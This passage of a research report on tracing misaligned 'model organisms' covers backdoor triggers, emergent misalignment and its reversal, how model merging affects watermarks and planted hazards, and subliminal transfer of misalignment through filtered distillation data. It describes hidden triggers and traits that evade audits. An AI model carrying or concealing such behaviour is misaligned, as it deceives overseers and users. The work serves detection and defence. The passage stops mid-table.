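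Emergent misalignment seems to be easier to reverse than a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned open models with 12 kinds of bad data, covering three subjects and four tasks. They then retrained each model on every kind of good data, and nearly all of this retraining brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not the good data matched the bad. Someone who fine-tuned such an organism for an ordinary purpose might therefore erase its signature without knowing it had one.

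The speed of the reversal is disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round did misalign the model. It isn't clear whether differences in length also sped up the reversal in the other experiments, so the number of examples needed is uncertain. The evidence that good data can suppress the behavior is still fairly strong.

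### What an examiner can observe

A model can also keep the behavior only in situations that resemble its original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. On the usual questions, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. That is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions, so the remaining hazard was small.

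The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad data in one dataset. The model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

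A behavior that appears only in a narrow context is a distinctive signature, but it is hard to find. Very few unrelated models would become malicious only when fish are mentioned, so the behavior would be strong evidence of where the model came from, or at least of its recipe. However, an examiner who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to mention fish. The laboratory might not know about the behavior either, because the researchers who trained the model may never have tested it in that context.

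Training an organism not to confess makes much less difference to an examiner with good records. After such training, the auditing-game replica kept exploiting the reward-model biases at about the same rate. To measure this without asking the model about itself, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases and had another model judge whether the answers showed the corresponding behavior. An examiner could run the same test on a suspect checkpoint.

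If the laboratory has lost the record of the trigger, the examiner can try to recover it from the weights or test similar prompts. Similar prompts sometimes work. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With that prompt, the models nearly always gave their name as Hitler. Some also did so when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", or even when it told them never to adopt unexpected characters. With the "be funny" prompt, the rate ranged from zero in some training runs to 90% in others. An approximate trigger is worth trying, but its failure would be only weak evidence against a match.

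The test can be risky because the examiner has to bring out the hazardous behavior. For many organisms, the risk is easy to manage. Zhan and colleagues checked whether the model wrote the upload command, so nobody had to run it. MO-0147 can review code that nobody will use. An organism that sabotages long tasks would need an isolated computer and fake data. If the suspect is available only through a company's servers, sending the trigger reveals it to the company and could set off the behavior in a live product. In that case, the examiner should try fingerprints or harmless marks first.

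### Gone or only suppressed

The fourth premise is that when the behavior disappears from tests, the danger has gone too. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It measures how much of the behavior disappears at first, whether the model remains capable, and how much of the behavior returns after more training on either the data that originally produced it or ordinary reasoning data.

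Both tests are useful, but the first needs a comparison. A clean model would also learn the behavior from the original bad data, so its return in the suspect doesn't prove that the suspect had kept any of it. The examiner should run the same training on a harmless fine-tune of the same base model. If the behavior appeared after 50 examples in the suspect but took 500 in the harmless model, the suspect had probably kept part of it. A return after training on ordinary reasoning data is less ambiguous, because that data shouldn't teach a clean model to misbehave.

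Wang and colleagues found a sign that some retraining only suppresses the problem. Retraining on correct health advice removed nearly all the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. An examiner who asked only general questions would conclude that both models were fixed.

Blocking the internal features linked to misalignment doesn't reliably prevent it either. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking them suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other directions in the same layer.

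Huang and colleagues studied removal when the defender doesn't know the original trigger. They worked with Qwen3-8B agents that could use tools, and proceeded in two steps:

1. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors.
2. The defender trains the model to behave normally when the second trigger appears. This removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived the first step.

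After the first step, some of the original triggers set off the second backdoor's response instead of their own. An examiner who looked only for the original response would have called those models clean. A better test is to compare the suspect model's answers with and without the trigger and look for any unexplained difference.

The signature can also remain when the dangerous behavior is mostly gone. In one version of the second step, the researchers taught the model to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the harmful action. The model still recognized that trigger every time but almost never took the harmful action. An examiner could use such an acknowledgment as evidence of descent.

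Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model whose original backdoor no longer worked. The model answered normally, but its middle layers still promoted some words related to the trigger. This is a reason to keep testing the model, but it doesn't show that the harmful action could return.

### What a negative test shows

How much an examiner can conclude from a negative test depends on how often a real descendant would fail to show the behavior. Suppose the examiner starts with a 50% suspicion that a model descends from MO-0147, and that 40% of its fine-tuned descendants would show nothing in the test. If unrelated models never show the behavior, the probability of descent after a negative result is

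$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1}\approx 0.29$$

The test has lowered the suspicion from 50% to 29%, which is not nearly enough to clear the model. Under the same assumptions, a positive result would be almost conclusive if the trigger and training data had stayed secret.

A negative test is somewhat better evidence about the hazard itself, because it can put an upper bound on how often the behavior occurs under the tested conditions, though that bound may still be too high to be reassuring. An examiner would need to run about 730 tests with the coding prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer from a model that gives them 0.41% of the time. The registry should therefore record the trigger, where the examiner placed it and how many tests they ran, along with the result. The parent field should stay the same, since a behavioral test can't change which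 model a checkpoint came from.

### Two suspects

Suppose an investigator has two suspicious models. Suspect A approves insecure code from the fictional company 60% of the time. Another team built it by training a Llama model on MO-0147's training data, so it contains none of MO-0147's weights. Suspect B is MO-0147 fine-tuned on ordinary programming tasks. In 500 tests with the trigger, it approved no more flawed code than Qwen3-14B does.

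The behavioral signature would pick out A and miss B. Comparing weights would do the opposite. Which one the registry should flag depends on what the flag is for:

| Purpose of the flag | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people who may use the model | Flag it as hazardous | Record its descent and its test results |
| Finding out who passed on MO-0147's weights | Do not flag it | Flag it |
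| Deciding what to test if MO-0147 turns out to have a second trigger | Test it, because it learned from the same data | Test it |

If the registry could flag only one of them to protect users, it should flag A. A company that used A to review code would be exposed to the hazard today, regardless of where A's weights came from. B would still fall under the default rule that a descendant counts as hazardous until someone shows otherwise. The 500 tests are a good start on showing that B is not hazardous, but they cover only one trigger.

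The two purposes also need different standards of proof. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing descent can make. If the registry listed A as a descendant of MO-0147, it would wrongly suggest that one of the laboratory's partners had leaked the weights. (Someone did leak the training data, but that may have been someone else.) A safety warning needs much less certainty, because an unnecessary warning means some extra testing for a developer, while a missed one could let insecure code into a product.

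A registry therefore needs separate fields for observed hazard and for descent, with the evidence for each. A's entry would record that A approves insecure code and that its parent is a Llama model. B's entry would record that its parent is MO-0147 and that nobody has yet found the behavior in B. If the laboratory later discovered a second trigger, it could use the descent field to find B and test it again.

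## What merging does to marks, fingerprints and hazards

A descendant of MO-0147 can have more than one parent. Someone who wants a model good at both code review and mathematics might merge MO-0147 with a mathematics model, perhaps without knowing that MO-0147 is a model organism. Merging takes little time; *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) reports merging two models with 7 billion weights each in about a minute and a half. If the merged model turns up, the laboratory will want to know whether its mark is still in the model, whether the weights can still be used to identify the parents and whether the model is still dangerous.

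### How merging works

Most merging methods start from the weight differences between the parents and a shared base. For two parents, A and B, the basic formula is

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda_A\,\Delta_A + \lambda_B\,\Delta_B$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the parents' shares. This is called task arithmetic. If the shares add up to one, the base cancels out and the result is an ordinary weighted average of the two models, $\lambda_A W_A + \lambda_B W_B$. The experiments below nearly all use such shares, so "averaging" covers both methods here. Task arithmetic also allows shares that add up to more than one, or a negative share, which subtracts what a model has learned.

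Averaging can cancel useful changes if one parent raised a weight and the other lowered it. TIES, a method designed to avoid this, has three steps:

1. It keeps only the largest changes in each parent's weight difference and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes, multiplied by the parents' shares, and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages the changes that have the same sign as the total and ignores the others.

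DARE prepares the weight differences for merging by deleting some of them at random. To compensate, it divides the remaining differences by the fraction it kept, so if it keeps 40%, it divides each by 0.4. The user then combines the results by averaging or with TIES.

This invented example has four weights and equal shares. The numbers are changes from the base, in thousandths. TIES keeps the larger half of each parent's changes, and DARE keeps a random half.

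| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless model | 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Averaging | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| TIES | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| DARE, then averaging | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In this draw, DARE kept the organism's changes to weights 2 and 4 and the harmless model's changes to weights 1 and 2. TIES discarded the harmless model's small change to weight 1, so the organism's change of 6 entered the merge at full size, as it would have even if the organism's share had been 10%. A large change can therefore pass through TIES at full size when no other parent's change to the same weight is kept, whereas averaging always shrinks it.

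### Why a mark and a hazard can separate

Averaging models' weights doesn't change their behavior in proportion to the mix. A planted answer can disappear suddenly when the merge makes another answer more likely.

A toy example shows why this matters. Suppose that the hazard and the mark each have a score that depends on the organism's share, $\lambda$, and that the response appears only when its score is positive:

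$$\text{hazard} = -2 + 6\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{mark} = -8 + 10\lambda$$

| Organism's share | Hazard score | Mark score | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.8 | −6 | Neither |
| 50% | 1 | −3 | The hazard only |
| 90% | 3.4 | 1 | Both |

The hazard appears once the share exceeds one third, but the mark is detectable only once the share exceeds 0.8. An equal merge of two models falls between these values, so an investigator who checked only for the mark would clear a dangerous model.

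A stronger mark would cause the opposite problem. If its score were $-1 + 10\lambda$, the mark would appear at any share above 10%, so merges with shares between 10% and one third would have the mark without the hazard. Real scores won't follow straight lines, and they will depend on the other parent and the merging method. But the laboratory trains the hazard and the mark separately, so there is no reason to expect them to disappear at the same share.

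### How marks fare

The sudden disappearance is real. In *DNF*, Xu and colleagues trained models to give a fixed answer to requests that were written in Shakespearean English and also contained certain planted words. They then merged each marked model with another of the same design. These are the percentages of secret prompts that still worked:

| Marked model's share | Mistral 7B, averaging | Mistral 7B, TIES | Llama 3 8B, averaging | Llama 3 8B, TIES | Falcon3 7B, averaging | Falcon3 7B, TIES |
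|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% | 87% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| 40% | 66% | 94% | 1% | 90% | 77% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 78% | 18% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 100% |

With averaging, the mark in Llama 3 dropped from 87% to 1% when the marked model's share of the merge fell from 50% to 40%. TIES preserved the marks at much lower shares, as the four-weight example suggests. In Falcon3, TIES preserved the mark completely at 10%, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

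A mark can also fail because it depends on the exact values of the weights. Cong and colleagues tested a "quantization watermark" on Llama 2 7B Chat. At full precision, the marked model answered almost everything with "You have activated the watermark", but at eight bits per weight it behaved normally. The watermark works only if each weight stays within a narrow range that rounds to the right eight-bit number. Merging the model with WizardMath, a mathematics model made from the same base, moved the weights out of those ranges. The mark appeared in 98% of answers before the merge, but in none after the models were averaged with the marked model's share at 60% or less.

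DARE followed by TIES had the opposite effect on this watermark. At equal shares, the merged model gave the watermark message 98.5% of the time but solved only 6% of the mathematics problems. Cong and colleagues attribute this to DARE's rescaling, which made the model repeat the message even at eight bits.

A laboratory can prepare a mark for merging by training it in a simulated merge. In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) simulated a merge of 10% marked model and 90% unmodified base model. They used the base model as a stand-in because they didn't know which models other people would merge with the marked one. They trained the mark until the secret prompt worked in the simulated merge, then released the marked model itself.

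The mark usually survived real merges. The researchers marked WizardMath and Llama 2 7B Chat with different secret answers and merged both with a third model. Even when WizardMath's share was 10%, its mark worked 93% of the time with averaging and every time with TIES. In another test, they merged marked WizardMath with up to six other models in equal shares. The mark generally persisted, but with TIES it disappeared when they added the last model, the Japanese-language Swallow.

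The training for Perinucleus marks by Nasery and colleagues also averages weights, with the original model getting a 75% share at each step. But the owner releases the averaged model, so this training, unlike MergePrint's, gives the marks no extra strength for a later merge. A laboratory therefore can't infer from the training method that the marks would survive one.

Marks that an investigator detects by pooling many answers should last longer than fixed answers. *KinGuard*, also by Xu and colleagues, teaches a model stories about two invented families and then tests whether it completes them better than other texts. The score is the chance that the model completes a randomly chosen family story better than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing gives 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. When the researchers merged a marked Llama 2 7B with WizardMath, the score stayed near 100% at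 every share and with every method they tried. This could reflect a small but consistent advantage on the family stories, and doesn't mean that the model remembers nearly all of them.

Statistical patterns in a model's text also pool evidence, but merging can still remove them. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* reports that merging strongly weakens text watermarks trained into the weights. Simulating merges during training helped here too. In tests on SLERP, a merging method that averages weights along an arc instead of a straight line, it raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

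### Why studies of Instructional Fingerprint disagree

Four teams merged models marked with Instructional Fingerprint, which makes a model answer jumbled prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The fingerprint survived fairly well in two teams' tests and mostly disappeared in the other two.

| Study | Marked model | Other parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | WizardMath | With averaging, 75% at equal shares and 0% at a 30% share. With TIES, 100% at both |
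| Yamabe and colleagues | WizardMath | Llama 2 7B Chat | With averaging, about 6–8% at equal shares |
| *KinGuard* | Llama 2 7B | WizardMath | Quickly lost |
| *DNF* | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Much more durable than Chain & Hash |

The merging method can't be the whole explanation, because Cong and colleagues and Yamabe and colleagues averaged the same two models in equal shares and got 75% and 6–8%. But they put the mark in opposite parents and scored the answers differently. Cong and colleagues counted an answer if the secret word appeared anywhere in it, and used only eight prompts, so 75% means six prompts. Yamabe and colleagues required the answer to begin with the word and sampled repeatedly. A merged model that wrote a short introduction before "hedgehog" would pass only Cong and colleagues' test.

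Some teams may also have embedded the mark more strongly than others. In fine-tuning tests, it survived completely in *DNF*, 34% of the time in the tests by Yamabe and colleagues, and not at all in KinGuard's Llama models. It also lasted longest under merging in *DNF*. Weak embedding would explain why both fine-tuning and merging removed the mark, but three sets of results can't prove this, especially since the models and fine-tuning data also differed.

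Cong and colleagues concluded that Instructional Fingerprint withstands merging because it scored 100% in every merge that kept at least 70% of each parent's performance, measured by refusals for the chat model and mathematics for WizardMath. That standard makes sense if the concern is a thief who wants both abilities. It is less suitable for dangerous models, because someone may add a small share of an organism to a merge for reasons unrelated to its original task, and averaging had already removed the mark when the marked model's share was 30%.

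### What the weights still reveal

If an investigator has the merged weights, comparing weight differences should reveal the organism at shares where a secret prompt no longer works. Suppose the two parents' weight differences are the same size and unrelated, so their cosine is 0. With averaging, the cosine between the merged model's weight difference and the organism's is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}}$$

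This gives 0.71 for a 50% share, 0.24 for 20% and 0.11 for 10%. Even 0.11 is far above chance, though the laboratory would still have to compare it with the results for harmless siblings.

The cosine also depends on how much each parent changed. MO-0147 is a light fine-tune, so its weight difference is probably small. If the other parent's difference were ten times as large, the weight difference of an equal merge would have a cosine of only 0.10 with MO-0147's.

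Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA estimates each parent's share of a merged model. The investigator supplies a list of possible parents, and the software searches for the combination of their weights that comes closest to the merged model. Sibling models have nearly identical weights, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so many combinations fit almost equally well. Ordinary rounding or noise can then determine which one looks best.

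The solution is to require the shares to add up to one. This doesn't exclude ordinary task arithmetic, because the base can count as a parent and take whatever share is left. For example, shares of 0.5 and 0.3 leave 0.2 for the base. If $y$ is the merged model, $x_0$ the base and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the other parents, the constraint turns the problem into

$$y-x_0 \approx \alpha_1(x_1-x_0)+\alpha_2(x_2-x_0)$$

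The software now compares weight differences, which are usually much less alike than full weights. In an invented example with four weights, the organism's differences are 1, 1, 0 and −2, and a harmless sibling's are 1, −1, 2 and 0. If the merged model's differences are 1, 0.2, 0.8 and −1.2, the organism's share must be 0.6 and the sibling's 0.4. The third weight gives the sibling's share, since $0.4\times2=0.8$, and the fourth gives the organism's, since $0.6\times(-2)=-1.2$.

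Bin Adil and Aamir checked modelDNA on merges whose makers had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combines three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so no share was off by more than 0.011. In NeuralPipe-7B the shares vary by layer, and the estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, so good shares don't prove that a model is a merge. modelDNA therefore measures what fraction of the best single parent's error disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. A sibling that isn't a merge can reach about 0.25, so the tool calls a model a merge only if it scores at least 0.30.

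NeuralPipe scored 0.78 and passed. Monarch scored only 0.219, so modelDNA labelled it ambiguous even though the estimated shares were nearly right. DARE's random deletions had added noise, and two of the parents were very similar, with a correlation of 0.987 between their weight differences. If two organisms were trained on similar data, the tool might likewise detect that both contributed to a merge but fail to determine how much came from each.

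modelDNA's results also depend on the list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch, and modelDNA correctly assigned Monarch a share of 1 when the list included it. When the list included only older ancestors, modelDNA assigned one of them a share of 0.44, though it did not classify the model as a merge. A registry that listed only its organisms as possible parents could get similarly misleading shares, so it should also include popular harmless fine-tunes.

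modelDNA rejects merges that change the number of layers, because the layers no longer line up. That rules out the Miqu descendants that people made by stacking or alternating blocks of layers. But such merges usually copy whole layers, so an investigator could compare each layer separately with every layer of the organism. The tool's results are encouraging, but they come from three related examples chosen by the people who built it.

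### What happens to safety and planted behaviors

The same experiments offer some evidence about how learned behavior changes in a merge. Before adding any marks, Cong and colleagues merged Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused 78% of 50 harmful questions, with WizardMath, which refused 22%. These are the merged models' refusal rates:

| Chat model's share | Averaging | TIES | DARE, then averaging | DARE, then TIES |
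|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 58% | 72% | 44% | 78% |
| 90% | 78% | 74% | 76% | 84% |

With the chat model's share at 10%, the merged model refused from 10% to 72% of the questions, depending only on the merging method. Two of those merges refused less often than either parent, though with 50 questions the difference from WizardMath's 22% could be chance. The scoring was also crude, since any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal" counted as a refusal. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 percentage points between methods.

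The chat model learned to refuse harmful requests in fine-tuning, just as MO-0147 learned to approve insecure code. A hazard might therefore depend on the merging method in the same way, although a hazard that needs a trigger could behave differently.

A merge can also combine one parent's behavior with the other's ability. A model merged with DARE and TIES, with a 60% share for the chat model, refused 86% of harmful questions, compared with 78% for the better parent on that test. It solved 50% of the mathematics problems, compared with 52% for the better parent. If the chat model had been an organism with a hidden hazard, the merged model might have kept the hazard and gained a skill it could use to do harm.

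Merging can also remove planted behaviors. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a small LoRA model on clean examples and merged it with a backdoored model. They also added text to the prompt that contradicted the backdoor's response. Together, the two steps reduced the backdoor's success rate by up to 98%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 90%. The 98% figure doesn't show how much merging would have achieved alone. The researchers also trained the LoRA model specifically to remove the backdoor, and merging with an ordinary mathematics model might do much less.

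*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parent models that pass safety checks can still produce an unsafe merged model.

### Marks and behavior in the same merge

None of these studies measured both a mark and a deliberately planted hazard in the same merged model. Cong and colleagues came closest by measuring refusals in their marked merges. The chat model refused 78% of harmful questions with the quantization watermark at eight bits and 74% with Instructional Fingerprint.

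| Mark in the chat model | Method | Chat model's share | Mark still works | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization watermark | Averaging | 70% | 2.5% | 68% |
| Quantization watermark | TIES | 80% | 17.5% | 74% |
| Instructional Fingerprint | Averaging | 50% | 75% | 28% |
| Instructional Fingerprint | TIES | 30% | 100% | 48% |

The merges with the quantization watermark kept most of the chat model's tendency to refuse but lost most of the mark. This resembles the middle range of the toy example, with refusals in place of the hazard. The merges with Instructional Fingerprint kept much more of the mark than of the refusals. So a mark can outlast a learned behavior or disappear before it, even with the same two parent models. Refusals are an imperfect stand-in for a hazard because WizardMath also refuses some questions, whereas an ordinary model would hardly ever show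 a hazard tied to a secret trigger.

### Labeling a merged model

A registry can't work out a merged model's hazard from its parents' labels. Somebody has to test the merged model itself with every trigger known for its parents, and run new capability tests, because its skills may come from a harmless parent. Until those tests are done, the registry should apply the default rule for descendants and label the model hazardous if any parent is.

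Merges should not be exempt just because the organism's share is small, say below 10%. In the refusal results, the chat model at a 10% share still passed on most of its tendency to refuse when the method was DARE and TIES. The registry entry should list every parent and its share, the merging method and its settings. Someone who can't obtain the merged model could then rebuild it from the parents and test the copy, though for DARE they would also need the random seed to reproduce it exactly.

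A laboratory could run a fairly simple experiment to measure how differently merging affects marks and hazards. It could put a mark in MO-0147 and merge the marked model with a harmless fine-tune of Qwen3-14B at nine shares, from 10% to 90%, using averaging and TIES, each with and without DARE, for a total of 36 merged models. Running 200 code reviews with the trigger and 200 without it on each model would take 14,400 reviews, in addition to the checks for the mark. If the hazard survived at shares where the mark did not, the laboratory would know not to clear a suspected merge just because its secret prompts had failed.

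## What distillation passes on

A distilled student contains none of the organism's weights, unlike a merged model, which keeps some of them. Suppose someone asks MO-0147 to review 5,000 pieces of code, then trains a Llama model on the reviews. The student's files won't match any hash in the registry. A fingerprint would correctly link the student to Llama, but not to MO-0147. An investigator also can't compare how each model's weights differ from its base, because the two bases have different shapes.

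If the reviews include code from the fictional company, the student can learn to approve its security flaws as it would learn anything else. Experiments since 2025 suggest that removing every dishonest review before training may not be enough to prevent this.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher to a student through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used the same basic procedure:

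1. They gave a chat model a trait through an instruction such as "You love cats." This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. They removed any output that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without the instruction.
5. They asked this student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and measured how often its answers expressed the trait.

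A student model can pick up its teacher's preference even when the training data is very strictly filtered. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) kept only lists of whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. After training on 30,000 of these lists, their Llama students named the teacher's favorite animal almost every time.

More worrying traits can pass in the same way. According to Askin and colleagues, Cloud's team found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Cloud's team also asked other models to inspect the data, but Hadley and Gultepe report that none of these checks identified the trait. A developer who read all the filtered reviews from MO-0147 and found nothing wrong would therefore have only weak evidence that the reviews were safe to train on.

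### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) restates it as the claim that a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either toward the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

A simplified version for small changes takes only two lines. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student tries to reduce the squared difference, its first step $d$ is proportional to $J^TJ\Delta$, so

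$$\Delta\cdot d \;\propto\; \Delta^TJ^TJ\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap between the two movements can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs in the training data.

Here is an invented model with two weights. Its output for the input (1, 2) is the first weight plus twice the second.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
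| Shared starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Student with a different start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A student that begins at the shared starting point has to raise its output to match the teacher's. Training therefore increases both weights, which moves weight 1 in the same direction as the teacher's training did. The student with a different starting point has to lower its output, so training decreases both weights and moves weight 1 away from the teacher's value. With other numbers, weight 1 might have moved toward the teacher's value, but this isn't guaranteed.

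Madl repeated one of Cloud's experiments, which shows the effect in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some spare outputs with no assigned meaning. Madl trained the teacher on digits, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, but it recognized digits well above chance. The cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total change predicted how much would transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

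The theorem shows that transfer can happen, but it does not establish how much to expect or whether models with different starting points can also pass on traits.

### The dispute over the conditions

Blank and colleagues argue that this kind of transfer happens only under narrow conditions. In their account, the instruction to love cats adds a roughly constant vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns to add a similar one. The vector makes a model talk about cats and also affects which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. A different model would therefore not learn the same vector from the numbers. In one test, adding its own trait vector to an OLMo model made the model worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait.

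They also found that, in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, preferences transferred only with low-rank training (LoRA) and an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. Full fine-tuning did not raise the preference above its original level, and neither did plain gradient descent, even though gradient descent fitted the training data about as well.

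Hadley and Gultepe also conclude that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that meaningless quirks in the weights help carry the signal. Two models would share such quirks only if they started out alike. However, the experiment supports the need for a shared start only indirectly, because the teacher and student had the same noise.

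In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur between models without a shared starting point. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differ in one respect at a time, such as their random starting weights, the order of their training data or the text itself. A set of public Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not, so the team retrained two models to get a proper comparison.

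Researchers trained thousands of student models on number sequences from teacher models that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The results show how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and how far such students typically exceeded their matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
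|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is real but usually small. In the third row, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas by chance more than 586 would have done so only 5% of the time. The effect was occasionally large, reaching at most 61 points, but the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

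Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference through full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. This required a much higher learning rate than Adam does. They cite two other groups that made plain gradient descent work, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce one of those groups' results using its settings.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Tang and colleagues measured the probability of one animal's name as the next token, while Blank and colleagues counted answers that expressed the trait. A rise of one or two percentage points would be easy to miss in a count of answers. The models also differ greatly, since most of Tang's detailed experiments used ones with 160 million to 1 billion weights and no chat training. Calling a shared start or low-rank training necessary therefore seems too strong, but both may make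 a large difference in the chat models that people distill.

Madl suggests that whether the teacher and student need a shared starting point depends on how the model represents the trait. A preference for a single word can pass to the student through relationships between words, which separately trained models represent in similar ways. When Madl excluded a company's name from the training signal, the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because similar words carried the preference. Sycophancy, measured as agreement with false claims, depended mostly on the network's inner layers. The student acquired it at about 0.63 of the teacher's strength, even when Madl excluded the words that signal agreement or correction. Four audits in two model families missed it.

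MO-0147's dishonesty about code seems closer to sycophancy than to a love of bears, so the animal experiments are weak evidence about whether the dishonesty would transfer through distillation to a student with a different base model. Nobody in this dispute has tested whether that kind of hazard transfers between unrelated models.

The disputed conditions affect which students a registry should examine first. If Blank and colleagues' finding about starting points held generally, filtered data from MO-0147 would endanger only students built on Qwen3-14B, and a fingerprint of the base would narrow the search. If low-rank training were also necessary, the registrar could rule out full fine-tunes. Tang's results mean that neither a different base nor full fine-tuning is enough to clear a student. A shared base is still a good reason to test a student early, since transfer through text was usually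 much stronger within the same model. These conditions don't apply to unfiltered data, because a student that sees the hazardous behavior openly can learn it whatever its base.

A shared base might also make the student easier to trace. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the teacher's. An investigator could compare a suspect model's average activation shift with the organism's. But separately trained models with the same trait might also match, and nobody seems to have tested whether this comparison can identify a teacher.

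### How the training method matters

Most studies of subliminal learning fine-tune the student on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of distillation. They had first used bad medical or sports answers to make the teachers misaligned. In full-distribution distillation, the teacher also writes the answers, but the student learns the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose.

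The students all started from the same Llama 3.1 8B chat model as their teachers, and a filter removed misaligned answers from the teachers' text. The original chat model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. These are the rates for the students after training on answers to varied everyday prompts or to mathematics problems:

| Method | Who writes the text | Varied prompts | Mathematics |
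|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
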